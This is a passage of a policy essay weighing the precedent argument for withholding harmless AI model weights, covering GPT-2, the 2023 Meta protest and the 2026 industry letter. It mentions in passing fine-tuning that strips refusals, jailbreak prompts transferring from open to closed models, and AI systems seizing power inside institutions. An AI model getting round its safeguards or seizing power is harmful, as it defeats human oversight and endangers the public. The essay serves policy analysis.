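# Restricting the release of present AI model weights to set a precedent: the argument and the case against it

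## Model weights, open release and the two questions in dispute

An AI developer that has trained a model must decide who may hold its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them and sell access to the model through a service. Some people who fear what future AI systems could do want developers to withhold the weights of present models too, even models they consider harmless, so that withholding is already normal by the time a dangerous model arrives. Others reply that present models do not threaten humanity's survival, that publishing them does good, and that fighting over them damages credibility and loses political support. Some of these critics fear an AI takeover as much as the people they criticise. Others want developers to test each model and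 use the results to decide whether to publish its weights.

"Present models" has meant very different systems over the years. In 2019 it meant GPT-2, a text generator whose full weights OpenAI at first withheld. In 2023 it meant Meta's Llama 2, and in 2026 it meant Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A claim that open models are safe or dangerous therefore means little without a specific model and date.

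### What a download contains

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model gives useful answers. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion, according to Shivam's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. When a model's weights are openly released, anyone with enough storage can download the result of that spending.

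An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service or its partners. Access to closed models varies. Some are used only inside the laboratory, some are available through a chat application, and some developers let paying customers build software on the model or even fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples.

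Customers of a closed service send requests to a model on the developer's computers, so the developer can filter and record those requests, change the model at any time or close an account. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on private machines without sending hospital records or client files to an outside company. They can also retrain it for a neglected language, study its internal workings, keep one version unchanged so that other scientists can repeat an experiment, and share altered copies with anyone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five distinctive properties of open models: wider access, easier customisation, local use, the developer's inability to withdraw access, and its inability to monitor or moderate use. Some of these properties bring both benefits and dangers, since linguists and criminals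 can both retrain a model for their own purposes.

People who have a model's weights cannot always use them. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They expect misuse of those models to concentrate among well-resourced groups, but add that one such group can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for people who could not have done the work themselves. Those people would still need machines able to run it.

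### What the developer gives up

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and closed services add filters that check inputs and outputs. A person running downloaded weights can leave the filters out; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling them trivial. The refusals are part of the weights themselves, but further training can undo them, even by accident when someone retrains a model on harmless data. Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive such changes, and Tse and colleagues regard leaving hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences so far. But a model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if a user supplies it.

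An assessment of an open-weight release has to consider the most harmful version of the model that a capable outsider could make from the weights, so a refusal in the developer's own chat window is weak evidence of safety. Closed models have a milder form of this problem. Users talk them out of their refusals, and Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning services can override a model's guardrails even when it never leaves the developer's computers. With a closed model, though, the developer can notice and repair the fault.

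Noticing misuse depends on seeing how people use the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot cannot see how people use a copy of Kimi K3 on someone else's server. Companies that rent out ready-to-use models are a partial exception, because they know which models they run, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them. Licences are a weaker tool. Ergo's licence lets a downloader run, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, subject to an acceptable use policy. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's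 models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it.

The developer also cannot recall the weights after release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies and share them again. Flaws are also harder to correct. The owner of a closed service can repair a flaw for all users at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a new version, which users who benefit from the flaw have good reason to ignore. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that the risk comes less from outsiders seeing a model than from their possessing it.

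A developer therefore cannot close a model it has published, though it can publish a closed one later. This gives an undecided developer some reason to wait, although waiting forgoes whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. A developer that publishes one model can still withhold the next. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019, released no further open-weight language model until its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and keeps its strongest models closed. Much of the dispute is about whether publishing one model makes it harder to withhold later ones.

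### Who releases weights at the end of 2026

Chinese laboratories lead in releasing open weights: Moonshot with its Kimi models, Z.AI with GLM, DeepSeek, and Alibaba with Qwen. Publishing brings them improvements from outside developers, which is valuable to companies that US export controls have cut off from the best chips. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then opened access through its service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The French company Mistral also releases weights. In the United States, Meta does so for part of its range, Google DeepMind has open-weight models beside its closed ones, and OpenAI has gpt-oss. Amazon (2026) joined them in December with Ergo, and its launch comparison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open as open-weight rivals. Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed,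 and OpenAI does the same with GPT-6 Astra. On a general index of model ability that Mozilla reproduces for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four open. On Amazon's own software-engineering test in December, the closed models led by a wide margin, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 85.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 80.8, compared with 65.4 for Ergo and 58.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both closed models on another coding test in the same announcement.

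### One decision, two questions

People who disagree about publishing a model may disagree about whether releasing it does more harm than good, or about whether withholding it would change what happens to later models.

The direct-risk argument, which answers the first question, is that a developer should withhold a model because it could do serious harm. The precedent argument rests on the second question. It is that a developer should withhold a model, regardless of how dangerous it is, because doing so makes developers more likely to withhold dangerous models later.

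Suppose two engineers work at a company that has just trained a model slightly weaker than several that anyone can already download. Both think that releasing it would give a criminal nothing new and would help some small firms. Both also expect the company to have a model within three years that could help someone make a biological weapon. The first engineer votes to withhold the current model because she thinks that a company which has built its reputation and customer base on publishing every model will publish the dangerous one too. The second votes to release it because he thinks the company will decide about the later model on its merits when the time comes. Further tests of the current model could not settle their disagreement, because they disagree only about how the company will decide on the later one.

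A simple inequality shows where each argument does its work. Let H be the harm that this release would add, B the good it would do, D the harm that would follow from releasing a later, dangerous model, and Δp the change in the probability that its developer withholds that later model if the present one stays closed. Withholding is then worthwhile when

H + Δp × D > B.

The direct-risk argument is that H alone exceeds B. The first engineer sets H at zero and relies on Δp × D. If B is 1 and D is 1,000, withholding only has to raise the probability by just over one in a thousand. The precedent argument is powerful because so small a change is enough, but it is hard to check because nobody can measure a change that small in how companies will behave years from now. Δp could also be negative if a campaign against harmless models makes its supporters look foolish, and a small negative number times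 1,000 is a large loss. B also grows with time, since a norm of withholding has to cover every harmless model between now and the dangerous one.

Laboratory tests of a model help estimate H, but estimating Δp requires looking at how companies and governments have behaved after earlier decisions to withhold or release. Evidence that Kimi K3 is harmless therefore does not answer the precedent argument. Proponents of the argument also need more than evidence that the models of 2029 will be dangerous, because they have to show that the decision about Kimi K3 would affect the decision about those later models.

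Someone can also want early rules without accepting the precedent argument. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote that the models of the time were arguably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They called for standards and risk assessments to be in place before models became that capable, but did not ask developers to withhold harmless ones. Developers that keep their own models closed do not necessarily accept the precedent argument either, since they may do so to sell access. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

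### Marginal risk and the size of the harm

Most researchers estimate H by asking about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search or other models, already make possible. If a fraudster can already write convincing letters with a model downloaded last year, a new model that writes them equally well adds almost no harm. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, concluded the same year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor and act. Both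 judgements concern models far less capable than today's.

Bengio and colleagues describe a known weakness of marginal risk as a measure, which is that small increases can add up. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release raised the possible harm by 5 per cent over the previous level, each might look acceptable, but ten would raise it by 63 per cent. The measure also covers only the release under study and leaves out how today's decision affects later ones, so a finding of zero marginal risk does not address the precedent argument.

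Risks also need to be distinguished by the size of the harm. An existential-scale risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or comparable damage that humanity would survive. Fraud, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and break-ins to computer systems, all of which Kapoor and colleagues examine, are far less severe than either. Writers do not always use the same categories. Seger and colleagues use "extreme risks" for significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions, which includes events well short of a catastrophe.

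A common objection to withholding weights is that present models cannot end humanity or take control from it. That may be true of a given model, and if so, it defeats the argument that releasing the model directly poses an existential risk. It does not answer the claim that the same model could help someone kill thousands of people or make fraud cheaper. A reply to that claim has to argue that the model adds little to those harms or that its benefits outweigh what it adds.

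Some risk assessments of open weights leave out loss of control. Tse and colleagues do so because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control worse than it is with closed models. That finding only compares open models with closed ones and would hold even if both were dangerous, so the omission doesn't by itself support the objection.

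## The case for restricting weights before models become dangerous

Someone who accepts the precedent argument can grant that Llama 2 or Kimi K3 is harmless and still want its developer to withhold the weights. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. At some point a developer will train a model that is too dangerous to release.
2. Nobody can undo a release of weights.
3. A norm of withholding takes years to form.
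4. Nobody can say in advance which model will be the first dangerous one.
5. Developers therefore have to practise withholding on models that are still harmless, or the norm will not exist when they need it.

Both sides accept the first step. According to *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a list of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, almost everyone agrees that models that could design new weapons of mass destruction call for great care. The second step is that weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them, and Seger and colleagues point out that this applies to leaks as well. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week they were circulating on the internet. A norm of withholding weights therefore has to include guarding them against theft.

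The claim that norms form slowly has less evidence. Seger and colleagues describe openness as a value that many AI researchers hold deeply after some thirty years of open-source software, and a contrary habit would presumably take time to form. But they also note that by 2023 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping leading models closed, partly for competitive reasons. Practice changed quickly at these companies, which stood to gain from secrecy. The claim is more plausible for developers whose business depends on publishing, because withholding weights would hurt that business.

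On the fourth step, Seger and colleagues observe that new abilities have often appeared unexpectedly, and that developers have found some only after deploying a model. A company that plans to withhold weights starting with its first dangerous model might therefore release that model's weights before recognising the danger.

Even if all of this is true, the fifth step could be false, because a developer might prepare for a dangerous model without withholding a harmless one. In an online discussion among people worried about AI takeover, held after Meta had released Llama and xAI had released Grok, one participant thought those releases did little harm. This participant asked only that anyone publishing a near-frontier model announce that they will stop at some point and give clear criteria for when, and worried that general enthusiasm for open source would make stopping harder later. Another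 participant cared little about any recent release but objected to the policy of treating release as good, because future models would be more competent and anyone holding their weights could run them without safeguards. Both were arguing about precedent, but only the second opposed open release as a policy.

### Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and began a staged release. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that other researchers had the skills to reproduce its results. Later that year, a student acted on the precedent argument and publicly explained why.

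Connor Leahy, who was studying at the Technical University of Munich, tried to do so. He estimated that he spent about 200 hours on the project and 600 to 800 euros on cloud services for building the dataset, testing the code and running experiments. Google supplied the computing power for training free through a programme for academic researchers. Leahy then announced that he would publish his 1.5-billion-parameter copy on 1 July. In an essay he argued, among other things, that releasing this technology might help society deal with misinformation. He asked anyone who disagreed to write to him and change his mind.

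The copy was weaker than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download from OpenAI. Leahy thought he knew how to fix it, and other people might have used it to build a better model, but as it stood it would have given a spammer nothing new. He later wrote that the failure had made him more inclined to publish, since most of the safety concerns no longer applied.

OpenAI contacted Leahy, and he spent about an hour talking with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. He came away believing that the company had debated its decision more thoroughly than its announcement suggested, but he still planned to release the weights. He changed his mind after talking with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Six days after his first essay, Leahy published a second, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, announcing that he would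 keep the weights to himself.

He stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2. His new reason was that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and "there need to be commonly accepted safety norms before that happens". Under the norm he wanted, a researcher with a safety concern could delay a release for further evaluation without being ridiculed or harming their career, even if the concern later proved mistaken. Without such tolerance, he thought, the pressure to publish first would weaken everyone's precautions.

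Critics replied that the gesture was symbolic, since withholding a model that did not work protected nobody. One suggested that Leahy had found a dignified way out of an embarrassing failure. Leahy agreed that the decision was "mostly symbolic" and said he wanted to signal good faith, because someone would one day succeed where he had failed, and cooperation should be the default by then. A defender added that a desire for status does not explain these events well, because an hour of friendly attention from a famous laboratory had not changed Leahy's plan.

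Calling Leahy's decision symbolic does little damage to the precedent argument, which recommends withholding harmless models. A stronger objection is that Leahy gave up a model nobody needed, whereas Meta would have lost users and influence by withholding Llama 2. His example is therefore weak evidence of whether developers would follow the norm when they had something to lose. Not everyone followed it at the time, either. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the GPT-2 release, mentions both Leahy's change of mind and a group of students at Brown University who published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

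Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build and publish a model like GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends the project by arguing that important safety research requires access to large models. Because GPT-3 already existed and no disaster had followed, the group was confident that models of that scale would not end the world. But it would have withheld a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do.

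EleutherAI thus accepted that nobody can foresee where danger begins, but drew a different conclusion, that developers should publish models of sizes people already have experience with and withhold larger ones. This rule deals with the uncertainty while leaving most harmless models unrestricted. But size is an imperfect guide to danger. People can fine-tune a model of familiar size for a harmful purpose or connect it to new tools, and it may then do things that earlier models of the same size never did.

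### The precautionary case in 2023

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and said it would keep releasing the weights of new models, while other leading models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, were closed. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks, even if those of 2023 did not. They cited Anthropic's tests with biosecurity experts, which suggested that a model without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology. Anthropic called the effect "likely small today" but thought it could become serious in two to three years.

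That forecast was for 2025 or 2026, so test results for present models can now show whether it was right. In 2023, Seger and colleagues argued for early measures because it was uncertain when models would become dangerous.

They proposed mostly procedural measures. Besides assessing the risks of a release, developers should consider alternatives such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors. They should work out with open-source communities which parts of a model are safe to publish, since weights, training code and data each make different things possible. Where the stakes are high enough, governments should enforce safety measures through licensing, liability law or fines.

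Seger and colleagues also allowed that a model too risky to publish at first might become safe to publish later, as safeguards improved and society became more resilient. They were therefore asking for delay in some cases. Someone who hopes to establish a lasting habit of withholding weights has to explain whether a later release would weaken that habit.

### The protest at Meta

Protesters organised by Holly Elmore planned to gather outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. They demanded that Meta take the risks of AI seriously, accept responsibility for harms its systems caused, and stop releasing model weights, which they called "irreversible proliferation". In their call to protest, they asked Meta to change course before it released more advanced models.

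insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) carries a statement in which Elmore objected to Meta's plan to keep publishing weights as its models improved. She criticised Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, for saying that he was not worried about bad actors gaining access to powerful AI, even at human level or above. She wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft, so that a system is safe before its release. A rule like that would leave room for publishing harmless models, provided that the developer could first show that they were harmless.

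The protesters also pointed to direct risks. In their announcement, they noted that Meta had published a base version of Llama 2 with no safety training, and that researchers had found language models could help scale up phishing or plan biological attacks. Peter S. Park, a researcher at MIT and director of StakeOut.AI, predicted that Llama 2 and its successors would make fraud and propaganda easier. A listener could reasonably have thought the protest was about the dangers of Llama 2, and even some sympathisers objected to its wording. But in the discussion beforehand, one supporter said the biggest concern was that Meta would still be sharing weights when its models were much more powerful.

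Elmore treated the event as an experiment. Before it, she wrote that the point about irreversible proliferation was harder to explain than she had expected, even to knowledgeable people. She expected her next several events to focus on a general pause in AI development, which she considered a better message for a public campaign.

### How one decision could influence the next

A precedent can work in at least four ways. One is by creating a professional norm, in which researchers expect caution from each other and think less of those who are careless. Leahy had such a norm in mind, and Lawfare urged the field to use the GPT-2 case to build a consensus on responsible publication. Solaiman and colleagues reported signs of similar caution elsewhere. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their GROVER model in steps, and Hugging Face decided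 against releasing some of its internal models. These laboratories might have been cautious anyway. A professional norm also depends on reputation, so it does little to restrain a company whose customers and admirers reward it for publishing.

A legal precedent can bind developers who do not share the norm. Once a legislature accepts that the state may stop a release, it can extend the rule to more models by changing a threshold, without arguing the principle again. Opponents understand this too, and if they expect a light rule to be extended, they will fight it as hard as a heavy one. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* describes the current fights as mostly about how many procedural constraints to "lock in now", and blames this on a breakdown of trust between people concerned with AI safety and people who want faster progress.

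The precedent also depends on the grounds for the restriction. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report from July 2026 that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a general ban, on national-security grounds. Such a ban would make it easier to exclude the next Chinese model but do much less to stop an American company from publishing a dangerous one, because officials would have established a rule about foreign suppliers.

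Restricting weights can also give institutions practice. When OpenAI lent unreleased versions of GPT-2 to outside research groups, it had to negotiate agreements on how they could use the model. Solaiman and colleagues published a generic version of the contract because they expected such partnerships to matter more as systems grew stronger. Contracts, testing methods and experienced staff remain useful whatever happens to the original model. But this practice doesn't require withholding weights for long. A government office could examine a harmless model for three months, learn most of what it could from the exercise, and then let the developer publish the weights.

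Finally, a developer or government that restricts weights early prevents some commercial dependence on open models. Companies that have built products on these models lose money when the supply stops, so they have a reason to oppose restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* cites Mozilla's report for the estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work, and says that 79 per cent of developers now build with them. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies backed open weights in a public letter, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*. The Decoder notes that most of the major technology companies behind the letter had business interests in open AI.

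This was a stronger reason to withhold Llama 2 in 2023 than it is to withhold a new model in 2026, because much of the dependence that an early norm might have prevented now exists. A restriction today could keep that dependence from growing, but only by imposing losses on firms that already rely on open models and are organised enough to resist.

### The condition for success

When the present model is harmless, H drops out of the earlier inequality. A campaign for withholding also has a political cost, C, so the precedent argument succeeds if

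Δp × D > B + C.

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of a later dangerous release, D is the harm that release would cause, and B is the benefit given up now. C covers losses on other issues, such as a legislator no longer listening to the campaigners about laboratory security. If the campaign makes a dangerous release more likely, that effect belongs in Δp, and including it in C as well would count it twice.

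Suppose, using invented numbers, that the later release would cause 1,000,000 deaths, and that the forgone benefits and political damage from restricting present weights would together be as bad as 1,500 deaths. Since 1,500 divided by 1,000,000 is 0.0015, the restriction is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of the dangerous release by more than 0.15 percentage points. A fall from 20 per cent to 19.8 per cent would be enough.

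The requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because Δp has to measure the fall in the chance that anyone releases a comparable model. Suppose the precedent makes one company 1 percentage point less likely to publish, but there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would publish an equivalent instead. The overall probability then falls by only 0.1 percentage points, and the argument fails. The number of potential rivals also grows as training becomes cheaper. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that by September 2022 a developer could in theory have matched it for $450,000. If the rival publishes a year later, D should include only the deaths prevented by having that extra year to prepare.

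A backlash could make Δp negative if companies published more in defiance of the campaign or lawmakers passed a rule protecting open release. If the chance of the dangerous release rose by 0.1 percentage points in the example, the campaign would cause 1,000 expected deaths in addition to the 1,500 it had already caused. Uncertainty about the direction of the effect also lowers the campaign's expected value. If the campaign had a 60 per cent chance of reducing the probability by 0.5 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction would be 0.1 points, which is again too small to offset the 1,500 deaths.

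For someone who fears extinction, D is far larger. With eight billion lives at stake and the same costs, a reduction of about one in five million would be enough. The benefits of releasing a present model then hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on whether the campaign makes the dangerous release more or less likely. Two people who both expect an AI takeover can therefore reach opposite conclusions about withholding Kimi K3 because they disagree about how companies and lawmakers will react. Leahy's decision shows that the argument can persuade an individual, but not that it changes what large developers do years later.

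### Who makes the argument in 2025 and 2026

Few people now make the precedent argument in public. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written after the companies' letter, asks who was leading the opposition to open weights and answers, "Nobody's admitted to it." Some supporters of open models suspected AI safety advocates and effective altruists because there was no more obvious opponent. In these years, PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of dangerous AI, do not appear to have prominently demanded that harmless models be withheld, and neither does MIRI. The evidence that they didn't ask for this is thin, since campaigners say many things in places that get little notice.

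MIRI's published work from the period has a wider aim than restricting weights. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 421*, reported on a paper by MIRI researchers about the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress. A person can support that goal without opposing open weights. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, calls for an end to frontier AI development and says that this does not require banning open-weight models, which are not about to start improving themselves. The writer discloses working for a company that serves such models.

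Most people who worry about open weights in 2026 cite direct risk. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, warns that users can easily remove safeguards and retrain a model on virology texts. It calls for serious discussion of the conditions under which developers should publish increasingly capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #176 Part 2* has a section headed "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". A reader who sees only that heading would think it refers to the models people can download today, though Mowshowitz may be mainly concerned with later ones.

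Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the companies' letter. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The software developer Simon Willison notes that Amodei's stated concerns were authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States, and the use of models in cyberattacks or biological attacks. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices were putting pressure on both companies. Even if that report is right, wanting to restrict a competitor's models is different from wanting to withhold harmless models as practice.

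Özcan and colleagues want developers to base decisions about how open a model should be on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context, "not on ideology or precedent".

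## The case for releasing present models

People who value open weights for their own sake usually begin with the benefits of a published model (B in the earlier inequalities) rather than with precedent, and they expect anyone who wants to stop a release to show what harm it would cause. Technology companies took this view in their July 2026 letter to the US government, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

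### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 had just come close to the performance of the best American models, and parts of the Trump administration were weighing restrictions on Chinese models. Nvidia's copy of the letter, dated 24 July, has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) lists more than 270 as of 3 August, including Amazon and EleutherAI but not Anthropic.

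The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also thought openness could make AI safer, because more people can examine a model and repair its faults. They asked the government to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a normal technique, and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against people who use it unlawfully to copy closed models.

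They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They proposed basing protections on "real and demonstrated harms". The letter does not discuss the precedent argument, but that standard rules it out, because the argument calls for restricting present models even if they are harmless.

### Competition and control

According to figures that Kapoor and colleagues cite, training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips. At the February 2024 cloud price of $1.80 an hour, that would cost about $6 million. A small company that downloaded Llama 2 could skip that expense and spend its money on adapting the model. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives more recent examples of savings. Lindy, which sells an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's closed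 Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money, and the founder of another American startup cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing.

Anecdotes like these don't show how large the benefit is across an economy. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues called the economic gains from open models largely undocumented, and warned that companies' choice of model might depend more on quality than on openness. They also doubted that open weights would do much to reduce the dominance of a few companies in chips and computing. Dario Amodei, in Anthropic's reply to the letter, agreed that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". These reservations limit the claim but don't refute it, since Lindy's saving is real even if a few companies still dominate chips.

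Control over a model matters most when its supplier withdraws it. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* cites this as one sign that Washington is increasingly willing to regulate. A foreign company running an open model on its own machines could have kept using it. It could also decide how the model should behave, whereas the developer of a closed model decides that for everybody. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing.

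Releasing a model's weights gives more control to users who have the hardware to run it. A small firm can't run Kimi K3 in its office, so it rents the model from a hosting company, which may handle its data and can close its account. The firm still has more control than a customer of a closed service, because it can move to another host that offers the same model.

### Scrutiny and research

Some research is impossible through a closed service. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a 2022 project that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech that the filters on most closed models would have suppressed. Other work, including some alignment research, requires looking inside the model. Buck Shlegeris had talked to Connor Leahy before Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2. Shlegeris later co-wrote a 2022 study that explained one behaviour of GPT-2's smallest version by tracing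 it through the model's components. OpenAI had published that version at the start, so the study is evidence for releasing small models but provides little evidence about releasing the large one OpenAI held back.

The same openness helps attackers. In 2023 researchers used open models to develop prompts that also bypassed the safeguards of closed ones. The work exposed a weakness developers needed to know about, but it also gave attackers a method. Amodei disputes the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

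Releasing weights also leaves much about a model hidden. Without the training data, a researcher can't trace how a bias got into a model, or check whether it scored well on a test because it had seen the answers. Researchers also need only some capable open models, not every new one. If last year's model is good enough for an experiment, withholding this year's does little harm to research. But an experiment on last year's model may miss behaviour that appears only in stronger ones, so the harm grows as the open models fall further behind.

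### Defence against attackers who have AI

The signatories argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Kapoor and colleagues had examined part of this question in February 2024 by looking at programs that search software for flaws. Defenders can search first and know the system better, though they have to find every flaw while an attacker needs only one. The researchers gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code containing a recently discovered flaw, and both models found it. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this purpose, and judged the added risk low. In reaching that judgement, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not shift the advantage to attackers.

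Amodei's doubt concerns biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even if everything went well. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in days, but people have to develop, test, manufacture and administer a vaccine. The letter's cybersecurity example gives no reason to expect defenders to have the advantage in biology.

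However, Amodei was writing about sufficiently capable models, and did not claim that Kimi K3 was one. His point counts against the general claim that wide access favours defenders, but it counts against releasing a particular model only if that model has the ability he fears. He wants mandatory tests before release to find out whether it does. The letter's argument is also incomplete, because defenders can use closed models too. Open weights help them only where a closed service is too expensive, refuses legitimate security work or can't receive confidential data.

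### Power in a few companies

If a handful of closed models runs much of an economy, a breach or fault in one of them affects everyone who depends on it. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, attacks on processor flaws that put a vast number of machines at risk because so many used Intel and ARM designs. The technology entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, is more concerned about research. Cloud computing and the modern software industry grew on an internet whose infrastructure no single company owned, and he argues that AI research isn't open if the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories.

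One objection to publishing weights is that it spreads power to people who should not have it. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* says it is easy to worry too much about terrorists, and treats North Korea becoming capable of killing billions as a more central risk. But it treats open models going rogue and spreading across the internet as less worrying than AI systems seizing power from inside influential institutions, where closed models also operate. Someone who takes both dangers seriously can't settle the matter by favouring openness or secrecy in general.

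The arguments about misuse and concentration of power are both weaker for present models. A harmless model would not give North Korea a way to kill billions of people. If it is also weaker than the best closed models, releasing it does little to limit the power of the companies that own those models. The argument from concentration is strongest for frontier models, which also carry the greatest risk of spreading a lethal ability.

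### Who stands to gain

Nearly all the companies in this dispute would profit from winning it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, Hugging Face distributes weights, and hundreds of startups want cheaper models. On the other side, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three most prominent companies missing on 24 July, would gain most from a crackdown. PPC Land reports that David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote that leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

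Two of the three, Google and OpenAI, then signed the letter. They still depended on closed models, but signing required little of them, since the letter calls for government action and doesn't commit signatories to publishing anything. That left Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at a valuation that might reach a trillion dollars, to defend a business model all three shared. Amodei answered the accusation by opposing a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, even though the ban would have helped him. He wrote that it would protect US developers from competition and do nothing to stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

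The letter's appeal to American leadership was also awkward. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who promoted it, had called Chinese open models "excellent", and Fortune (2026) pointed out that Xi Jinping was making a similar case for openness at the same time.

### Marginal risk, step by step

If only demonstrated harm can justify a restriction, someone has to measure the harm that a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for doing this, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that appears to be written for one particular victim, shows how the method works.

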